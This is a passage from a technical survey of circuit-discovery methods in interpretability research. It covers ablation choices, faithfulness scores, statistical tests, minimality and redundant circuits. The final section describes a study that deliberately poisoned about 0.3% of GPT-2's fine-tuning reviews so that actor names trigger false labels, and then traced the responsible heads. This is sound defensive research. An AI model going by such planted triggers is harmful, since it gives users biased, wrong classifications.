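Two ways of testing whether a circuit is sufficient are not equivalent. The first is to run the "kill" question and overwrite everything outside the circuit, so information about "kill" can reach the output only through the circuit. The second is to run the "list" question and restore the circuit's "kill" values. This test is more lenient because the restored values can also pass along edges outside the circuit.

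Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They used averages to replace whole heads at specific token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of heads, the score rose to nearly 150%, which is worrying because ablating edges most closely matches the circuit diagram. Using values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. In another published circuit, which identifies the sport an athlete plays, the same switch from averages to single prompts reduced accuracy to zero, because a value from a single prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong sport.

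Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher result. Suppose the model's gaps on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4.0 and 1.1. The ratio of the averages is 1.24, but the average of the ratios is 6 because the second prompt has a ratio of 11. Many false positives have gaps near zero, so this problem would be common. F is less sensitive to it because it divides by the distance between the model's gap and the empty circuit's gap, not by the model's gap alone.

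The percentages for single IOI prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50 points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

Miller and colleagues also revisited ACDC's poor results on the compiled tracr models. In these models, replacing an activation with its value from another list preserves information about positions, so a circuit can leave out an edge that carries only positions. Under zero ablation, the circuit needs that edge. Conmy and colleagues searched with values from other lists but counted the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, and made the two rival methods select edges as well, all three methods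 recovered the circuits perfectly.

So the correct circuit for a set of prompts may depend on the choice of ablation. For the "kill" question, replacing edges with their "list" values tests what makes the model treat the two questions differently. Replacing them with zeros also tests how the model recognises a yes-or-no question and answers in that format. Both are reasonable things to study, but a circuit found with one ablation can fail a test that uses the other. Miller and colleagues' firmest advice is to test a circuit as it is described, using edge ablation for a set of edges and position-specific ablation for a circuit that specifies positions.

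### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to remove some of this arbitrariness. They distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm the output. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the model treat the prompt as a different one or by creating a conflict that never occurred in training. If a head's output on the "kill" question is replaced with its output on the "list" question, the head no longer signals "kill", but it may also signal "list". Only the harm from deletion shows how important the original information was.

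Their solution is to replace the component with the constant that does the least damage. For a component A, the constant is

a* = the a that minimises the average over prompts x of L(M(x; A = a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's output, M(x; A = a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss such as the KL divergence. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent. When they ablate edges, they use one constant for all of a component's removed outgoing edges.

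No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of different constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. This applies to zeros, means and values from randomly chosen prompts, but not to values from a matched corrupted prompt, which depend on the clean prompt because the two share most of their words.

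On IOI, the loss from optimally ablating a typical head or MLP was 11% of the loss from zero ablation and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss from zero and mean ablation to spoofing. For circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation achieved a KL divergence 32% lower than ablation with matched corrupted prompts and 62% lower than mean ablation.

Optimal ablation also narrows the measured gap in loss between hand-built circuits and those found by search. Under the other ablations, Li and Janson's search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% lower loss than the hand-built IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. They take this as a sign that the older tests were unfair to the hand-built circuit, because researchers had chosen its heads after carefully studying what they do. The argument is plausible,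 but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is close to the truth, and Variengien's scrubbing experiments gave reason to doubt that.

The best constants depend on which edges remain, so ACDC would have to train new ones for every candidate circuit. Trained constants work better with trained masks, because gradient descent can adjust both together.

Every false positive in the set has the same answer, so training can build that answer into the constants. If the model's gap is near +2.0 on all of them, gradient descent could set a few late components to values that always add the right amount to "yes". Even an empty circuit would then seem to reproduce the false positive. Adding harmless questions that the model clears makes this harder, because the same constants must also allow a negative gap. One should also train constants for the empty circuit and report its gap. If that gap is already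 positive on the false positives, a good score for the pruned circuit is only weak evidence that the circuit explains them.

### Statistical tests for a circuit

A researcher still has to decide whether the numbers from steps 4 to 7 are good enough. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues) turns this decision into a series of statistical tests. Its three strict tests assume that the circuit is ideal in some respect (the null hypothesis) and check for evidence against that assumption.

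- Equivalence: the null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the model on about half of the prompts, within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The test counts how often each one scores higher.
- Independence: the null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is gone, the score of the rest of the model is statistically independent of the full model's score. The test compares the measured dependence with what remains after shuffling the pairs of scores.
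- Minimality: the null hypothesis is that removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. To get irrelevant edges, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges. They repeat this 1,000 to 10,000 times and require the circuit's own edge to matter more in over 90% of cases.

The tests covered the two tracr models and four circuits that researchers had found by hand. Induction here is the task of completing a repeated sequence.

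| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

(The caption in the paper describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would make it a failure. The text treats ticks as passes, and only that reading fits the compiled models, whose circuits are known.)

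The equivalence test ignores the size of a difference, a serious weakness for work on false positives. In the invented example, circuit A is above the model on two prompts and below it on two, so a large sample with the same pattern would pass. Circuit B is slightly below the model on every prompt and would fail. A circuit can also pass because there are too few prompts to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real one. A pass on 20 held-out false positives would therefore be weak evidence.

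Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The researchers build each random circuit by adding paths from the input to the output until it has enough edges, so it is at least connected. They measure faithfulness by the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each prompt, so errors on different prompts can't cancel and make a circuit look more faithful than it is, as they do for circuit A. The sufficiency test checks whether the candidate is more faithful than at least 90% of these random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the candidate must be more faithful than 96 of them.

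Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size is a weak test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, presumably because even random circuits that large usually lack some essential edge. The Docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the edges. A false-positive circuit that is no more faithful than random circuits of its own size has therefore failed badly, but passing this test does not show that it is a good explanation.

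The necessity test was harder to interpret. Knocking out any of the four hand-built circuits did more damage than knocking out an equally large random set of edges from outside it. For Docstring, this was no longer true when the random set could come from anywhere in the model. More surprisingly, knocking out every edge in GPT-2 did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit when the edges were given values from corrupted prompts, but not when they were set to zero. One likely reason is that replacing the values on every edge makes the model behave as it normally would on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some of them gives later components conflicting information. For the same reason, the gap in step 5 could fall well below −3.0 without the circuit being especially important.

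About half of the edges in the published Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the published IOI circuit could be removed, one by one, with little effect on faithfulness. For IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, which Shi and colleagues connect to the negative name movers.

### Looking for the worst prompts

A circuit can do far better than random circuits on average and still fail completely on some prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these failures in three hand-built circuits. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs, and examined the pairs with the highest divergence.

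| Circuit | Average KL | 99th percentile | Maximum | Average KL with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". GPT-2's top answer is "Tiffany" by a wide margin, but the circuit's is "them", and "Tiffany" is not in its top three. On Docstring, 7 of the 10 worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contains a variable called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word was not in the clean prompt. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

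The test behind the first three columns of numbers is harsh because a corrupted IOI prompt could mention a different place and object as well as different names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit does not involve places or objects. With the original pairing, the averages fall to the values in the last column, but some failures remain. The worst IOI case is still more than 15 standard deviations above the average, and in such cases the circuit confidently repeats the subject or takes a name from the corrupted prompt.

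"Adversarial Circuit Evaluation" notes that many of the worst IOI prompts involve romantic objects and suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active on those prompts. Among the ten worst pairs, four mention a kiss, two a necklace, and four a basketball. Three of the dataset's eight objects are romantic, so the top ten alone are weak evidence. Still, an investigator could use this kind of pattern to choose which prompts to add before pruning again.

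For a false positive, the original style of pairing is the fairer test, because a corrupted prompt about balloons would change the topic along with the trigger. The investigator should also sort by the difference in gap, because the KL divergence can be large even when both the model and the circuit output "yes".

A rough bound needs only a modest number of prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive how many independent samples are needed to bound a given percentile. With 59 samples, there is a 95% probability that the largest observed value is an upper bound for the 95th percentile. So if the circuit's gap is within 0.5 of the model's on 59 randomly chosen held-out false positives, one can be 95% confident that it is within 0.5 on at least 95% of false positives from the same source. The circuit could still fail on the remaining 5%, or on false positives of another kind.

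### When the worse circuit gets the better score

All these tests assume that, of two circuits, the one with the better faithfulness score is the better match. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (preprint, October 2026), asking whether the score can be wrong even when no search algorithm is involved.

They started from published circuits for four tasks in trained language models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and completing acronyms) and from ten small models in the InterpBench benchmark, whose circuits are known. From each circuit they removed between one component and 75% of the components and put in the same number from outside, so that all the edited circuits had equal size. They gave each circuit two scores:

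- Faithfulness is the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
- Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, mistakes included, always under resample ablation. For Greater-Than, Q instead measures how often the circuit's answer is correct.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits:

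| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the InterpBench models, resample ablation misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one. Zero ablation misranked 72% in one of these models, and the circuits it ranked higher had a Q 61 percentage points lower on average.

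Geng and colleagues then compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a version of Subnetwork Probing that selects edges. On the four language-model tasks, resample ablation misranked 13.2 to 24.4% of circuit pairs, depending on the method. Logit and probability differences did about as badly as the KL divergence. All three measures sometimes favoured the same worse circuit, so their agreement does not reliably show which circuit is better.

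Their explanation is context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score high because it tolerates the replacements well. To test this on 100 misranked pairs, they restored the original signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of edges per pair and required the correct order to return on both the validation and held-out prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available edge groups was enough.

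The misranking rates under resample ablation overstate the problem, because most of the differences are small. Among the edited language-model circuits, the median loss from picking the wrong circuit was one percentage point of Q. On IOI, that is 3 answers out of 300, since each of the 100 prompts runs with three different corrupted prompts. Only 12% of the misranked pairs differed by five points or more. Some of the smaller reversals could easily change with another sample of prompts. Some may not be errors, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still give a different answer on one or two prompts where the answer is close.

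Q is also a debatable standard because it depends on resample ablation, so it can suffer from the same distortion as the score it is used to check. Geng and colleagues accept that Q measures behaviour and cannot show whether a circuit contains the model's mechanism. The restoration experiment supports their explanation, but it allowed 50 attempts per pair, so some reversals may come from the search alone. A useful control would measure how often the same search reverses rankings that were correct.

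A single faithfulness score is not a reliable basis for choosing between circuits for a false positive, especially under zero ablation. It is sensible to also compare the circuit's answers with the model's on held-out prompts. If those prompts are all false positives, Q becomes error agreement, the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit repeats. The Greater-Than version of Q would not work here, because correcting the model would raise a circuit's score.

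Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods record which outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the components that send those signals belong in the circuit, but they do not offer a replacement for faithfulness. Restoring the signals during evaluation would not solve the problem, because they may carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself. A circuit for the "kill" question could then appear to raise the false alarm on its own when part of the cause was outside the circuit.

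## Whether the smallest circuit is minimal, unique and used by the model

A researcher whose circuit passes the held-out tests may want to call it the smallest circuit behind the false positive. That description makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Removing any single edge would lose the false positive.
- No circuit with fewer edges reproduces it.
- The full model arrives at its wrong answer by means of these edges.

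A single greedy pass, as in ACDC, doesn't establish that a circuit is minimal, unique or used by the model. It can keep an edge that becomes unnecessary later, as happened with B in the four-edge example with τ = 0.75 when ACDC tested B before C. It also can't find a smaller circuit that requires removing several edges at once. And because it only compares outputs, it can't distinguish the path the model uses from another path that gives the same answer.

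### What different searches guarantee

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define four grades of minimality. They assume a fixed pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, such as a limit on the circuit's total KL divergence from the model. ACDC instead limits the increase in KL divergence at each step, so their guarantees don't cover ACDC as it stands.

They illustrate the grades with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components feed into an exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1:

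- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ ⊕ x₂.
- v₆ always outputs 0.

Identical signals cancel in an XOR, so the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit passes the test only if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
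| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components passes | v₁ |

(For the weakest grade, Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as the example. But removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

A greedy search on this network can remove only v₆, whatever order it uses and however many passes it makes. It stops with five components even though v₁ alone is enough. To reach a smaller circuit from there, a search would have to remove at least two components at once, such as v₂ and v₃.

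Hadad and colleagues compare three searches. One, a binary search, fixes the order in which components are removed and tests the circuit left after half the removals. If that circuit passes, the search continues among the smaller circuits, and otherwise among the larger ones. It stops when it finds a component whose removal turns a pass into a fail. The last column shows their results applied to the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

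| Search | Guarantee | Tests for GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit | About 15 |
| One greedy pass | Visits a quasi-minimal circuit on the way | 32,491 |
| Greedy passes until nothing changes | Ends at a locally minimal circuit | Up to 528 million |

The worst case in the last row assumes that each pass removes only one edge. In practice a few passes might be enough, so it seems worth running at least two on a circuit of a few hundred edges.

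One pass of pruning produces a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotone, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. An edge that was necessary in a larger circuit is then still necessary in the final one. But a test that limits how far the circuit's gap can be from the model's is not monotone. In the four-edge example, A alone has a gap of 2.5, close to the model's 2.6, and adding B raises it to 3.3.

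Hadad and colleagues construct a monotone test by requiring the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous region, and for every value that the components outside the circuit can take over that region. The proof also assumes that the network could reach any mixture of activations from different inputs by itself. This is a strong assumption because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

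Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. To get a lower bound on size, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes at least one component from each blocking set can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit, so its size is a lower bound. In some of their runs, the greedy circuit matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

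The experiments used small image classifiers, with neurons or convolutional filters as the components. Average circuit size ranged from 5 to 66 components. Proving that a circuit held throughout a region of inputs took between 3 and 90 minutes on average. The usual approach of testing sampled inputs took less than a second, but only 9.5 to 46.5% of the circuits it found held throughout the region. Verification tools still don't work well on transformers, so nobody can yet offer such a proof for a false positive in a language model.

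### When either of two causes is enough

Redundancy in a model also makes it hard to find every cause of a false positive. Chen and colleagues analyse circuits as combinations of three types of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute separately.

Suppose a late component in the invented classifier raises the gap by up to 5 logits, and two earlier heads that respond to "kill" can activate it. The gap then depends on how many of the two heads have their value from the "kill" question and how many have their value from the "list" question:

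| Gate | Both "kill" | One "kill", one "list" | Both "list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +2.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| OR | +2.0 | +2.0 | −3.0 |
| ADDER | +2.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |

With an OR gate, ordinary pruning starts with a gap of +2.0 and replaces the first head's value. The gap doesn't change, so the search removes that head. Replacing the second head's value would now lower the gap to −3.0, so the second head stays. The resulting circuit has one head and a recovered fraction of exactly 1.

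But the circuit is incomplete. If we remove it from the full model, the first head still activates the late component and the gap stays at +2.0, so switching off the head in the circuit would not reduce the false positive. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that score each edge by its gradient can do even worse, because neither input matters while the other is present. Both inputs then score near zero and are pruned.

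To fix this, they also prune in the other direction. This search starts from the "list" question, inserts "kill" values, and keeps each edge whose insertion changes the output. Inserting the "kill" value at either input to the OR gate raises the gap from −3.0 to +2.0, so the search finds both. But it misses the inputs to an AND gate, because inserting only one "kill" value there has no effect. Combining the circuits from the two directions recovers all the inputs.

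The comparison also shows which kind of gate an edge belongs to. Edges that appear only in the ordinary direction belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the reverse direction belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues warn that the two searches need equally strict thresholds, or some ADDER edges will be mislabeled. A greedy search can also mislabel edges. In the OR example, it keeps one head in the ordinary direction and both in the reverse direction, so the head kept in both directions looks like an ADDER input. Testing each edge while leaving all the others unchanged avoids this.

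In the circuits Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. The analysis is simplest when the receiving component connects directly to the output. The researchers acknowledge that further gates between the component and the output make individual effects hard to isolate.

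The combined circuit is larger than it needs to be to remain faithful. The smallest faithful circuit contains only one input of each OR gate, so a researcher has to choose between finding the smallest circuit and finding every cause. The smallest circuit isn't unique, because each head in the example is sufficient by itself.

### Searching for a different circuit on purpose

How different can two circuits for the same behaviour be? Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained edge masks on GPT-2 to find one circuit for IOI, then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

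overlap penalty = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

Here E is the set of all edges, R is the set already used, lₑ is the trained score of edge e, and σ(lₑ) is roughly the probability of keeping it. The rest of the loss rewards a circuit for doing the task, for being small, and for leaving the remaining edges unable to do the task. Edges outside the circuit are set to zero instead of corrupted values. The paper calls a subgraph that works under these conditions a "sheaf".

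| | Edges | IOI accuracy | Accuracy of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Circuit B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Repeating the search produced 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. The search found a circuit for IOI with only three edges, and excluding any one of them still left other good circuits to find.

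*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that these circuits are several mechanisms that coexist in the normal model, not just backups that take over after damage, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

 

Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, which would make the circuits less independent than their low overlap suggests. Alternatively, B may work only when the rest of the model is switched off, in which case its success is weak evidence of what the intact model does.

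The accuracy criterion is also lenient. A circuit passes on a sentence if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even if its logit difference is far from GPT-2's. A circuit for a false positive would also have to match the size of the model's logit difference. This would probably rule out many of the alternative circuits, including very small ones.

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation for why, under certain assumptions, several faithful circuits with little overlap should exist. The number of possible subgraphs grows extremely fast with a model's depth and width, and models are thought to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). The theory leaves out biases and layer normalisation, so it is better evidence that such circuits are possible than that a particular model uses them.

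### Different edges, same computation

Makou and colleagues studied how much circuits vary when no one deliberately makes them differ. Their main task is to copy from a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output "D". They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and ran ACDC on three samples from each. Repeating this on five Pythia models produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

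The circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from the same band shared from 39% of their combined edges in the largest model to 80% in the smallest. Circuits from different bands shared 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points less, a small but statistically reliable difference. In the largest model, only 15% of the edges found appeared in every condition.

But the differences had little effect on what the circuits did:

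- In the four models above 70 million parameters, edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Edges found in only one band rarely reappeared in another sample from that band. Only 1 to 2% were stable.
- Adding one band's special edges to the common core helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as it helped that band.
- Swapping internal representations between bands showed that they were interchangeable.

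Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many equivalent subgraphs, and that a difference in edges between two circuits is not enough to show a different mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found two mechanisms in these models.

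The equivalence has limits. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. The study also can't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

These results are compatible with the near-disjoint IOI circuits, because a search with an overlap penalty shows how little two working subgraphs can overlap, while repeated ACDC runs show what an ordinary search tends to return. For a false positive, the repeated runs suggest repeating the pruning on several samples of prompts and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the copying experiments.

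Makou and colleagues also show that a lenient test can hide such differences. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, so a head selected for a single connection can influence everything after it. Source-level accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy for the same circuit. A test that keeps thousands of unselected edges therefore doesn't show that the 300 selected edges can reproduce a false positive on their own.

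The discovery method also matters. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits were far less accurate than ACDC's circuits of the same size. Makou and colleagues point out that gradient methods rank edges independently, so the top edges may not connect into a working path. If EAP-IG needs 2,000 edges to reproduce a false positive, a smaller circuit may also reproduce it.

### Circuits that vary from prompt to prompt

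So far, each circuit has had to cover a whole set of prompts. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a preprint, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, works backwards from the answer's logit without patching:

1. Find the components that directly affect the logit.
2. For each attention head involved, split the signals that determine where it attends into separate directions, and estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight.
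3. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges to the components that wrote them.
4. Repeat the process for those components.

Franco and colleagues used 3,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, with 15 wordings and two orders of the names, and found that none of the three models they studied had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and architecture, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor separated them cleanly. The families were most distinct when the researchers compared the particular signals on each edge, and less distinct when they compared edges alone.

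Makou and colleagues object that this work did not test whether a circuit from one family also works on prompts from another. Some of the families, such as the circuits for rare and common words, could therefore be different samples of the same mechanism. A real difference in mechanism is more plausible for the two orders of names, because changing the order changes where the relevant information is.

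A circuit pruned on both the questions about killing a process and those about blowing up a balloon might combine two separate routes to "yes", and no single prompt would need all of it. One way to check is to prune on each group separately, then test each circuit on the other group's prompts. The ACC++ results don't yet show whether errors have their own circuits, because Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly.

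### Circuits that look interpretable but are not what the model uses

Even a small, stable circuit with understandable parts may not show how the model works. The clearest evidence comes from weight-sparse transformers, which researchers train with most weights set to zero to make their circuits easier to read. A replication on three simple tasks confirmed that these models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models and that the circuits look interpretable, but it also found several signs that the circuits were not faithful.

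One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes for it. The replication then changed the targets to nonsense, so that the correct answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. Like the tests on reset networks, this shows that a search can assemble a behaviour from parts that serve other purposes.

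In the circuit for the real pronoun task, one attention head had lost the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and weakly to everything else. In the full model, the same head attends strongly to the name, so a researcher who looked only at the circuit would miss how the model finds the name.

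Another test used sentences with two people, in which the pronoun had to match the gender of the first. The pruning prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the circuits they produced failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of such prompts right, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

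These circuits were pruned using zero ablation to produce the correct answer rather than the model's answer, which probably made the problem worse. Layer normalisation also contributed. Pruning shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation scales it back up, so a few nodes can affect the logits much more than they do in the full model. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits larger, but it improved their behaviour on new prompts in one model and worsened it in another.

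### Pruning under random and adversarial ablation

The effects of ablations can also cancel, which is a more general problem. In the four-edge example, removing B and C together barely changed the gap, although removing either one alone would have changed it by at least 0.7. A test that removes everything outside the circuit at once therefore makes both look irrelevant. With thousands of connections to choose from, a search can find combinations whose effects cancel in just the way required to pass the test.

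Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter requirement that the output stay the same whichever of the supposedly unimportant parts are removed, fully or partly. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents, about 10,000 of which are in use. On a given input, each subcomponent gets an importance g between 0 and 1 and a mask m anywhere from g to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be left on, switched off or set anywhere in between.

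There are far too many combinations of masks to test, so training uses some random masks and some from an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the masks that damage the output most. Training then searches for the lowest importance values that preserve the output under both kinds of mask.

Given the prompt "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Pruning on this prompt without random or adversarial masks left 6 subcomponents, and pruning with both kinds of mask left 150.

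| Pruned graph | Probability of "her", other parts off | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | – |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The pathways match the strongest parts of the larger graph almost exactly, so the small graph is incomplete rather than wrong. But it makes the other 144 subcomponents look unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that uses masks to find subnetworks.

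Both graphs predict "her" more confidently than the model does, because the pruning objective rewarded predicting "her" rather than matching the model's confidence of 0.586. On a false positive, the same objective would favour a circuit that exaggerates the mistake. A better objective would be to match the model's gap under every mask.

The stricter requirement would also help with minimality. A circuit would pass only if every larger circuit containing it also reproduced the output, so adding edges could never make a passing circuit fail. Because this makes the test monotone, Hadad and colleagues' result implies that one greedy pass would end at a subset-minimal circuit. In practice, one can only sample the larger circuits, so the guarantee is approximate.

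It is unclear how strong the adversary should be. For the decomposition of the whole model, the KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider full robustness desirable, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference from unused parts to break an otherwise sound explanation. In their evaluation, they restrict the adversary to the same choices for a whole batch of inputs. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations a researcher expects to perform.

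Their method prunes pieces of weight matrices, but one could adapt it to prune edges. Each training step would give every edge outside the circuit a random or adversarial blend of its "kill" and "list" values, instead of just its "list" value, and the circuit would have to keep the gap near +2.0 throughout. The resulting circuit would probably be larger than an ordinary pruned one, as with the princess, and each adversarial step would need extra runs of the model.

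## False positives traced in practice: reviews, code and needless refusals

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trace language model errors or biases that resemble the false positives discussed so far. They looked for the responsible parts of the model with patching, gradients or activation statistics, and none ran a pruning algorithm on a false-positive gap. Only one tested whether the parts it found reproduce the error.

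### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues deliberately created the cause of the error. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to label film reviews "A" (negative) or "B" (positive), and edited about 0.3% of the training reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. In one version, they arbitrarily chose Morgan Freeman as the "good" actor and Adam Sandler as the "bad" one.

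Negative reviews that mentioned the good actor often became false positives. On average, four GPT-2 models classified 30% of negative reviews as positive with the original names and 67% with the good actor's name. The size of the effect depended on the model and the actor. The rate rose from 20% to 44% with Morgan Freeman and from 33% to 84% with Meryl Streep.

Most of the tracing concerns the opposite error, in which the bad actor's name makes the model call a positive review negative. Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching on 200 reviews. They replaced the name with a random one of the same gender and token length, and measured the change in the difference between the "A" and "B" logits. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. They call these label heads. A second round of patching showed that the heads depend mainly on the first MLP. In their account, early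 MLPs attach features to the name, and the label heads then read those features and push the output towards a label.

A supplementary run covers actual false positives, which are negative reviews with the good actor. Its three strongest heads were 11.1, 10.6 and 11.2, two of which also appear in the main analysis. But a repeat of the bad-actor experiment gave 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6, and some other runs also include a head in layer 9. The mechanism seems to stay in the last few layers, though the heads vary between runs.

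To test the circuit, the researchers ran reviews with a random name and restored the bad actor's values only on the paths from the first MLP to the label heads and from those heads to the output. On positive reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points. Restoring the values on these paths lowered it by 11.0 points, which the paper reports as 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, the paths accounted for 69% of the effect.

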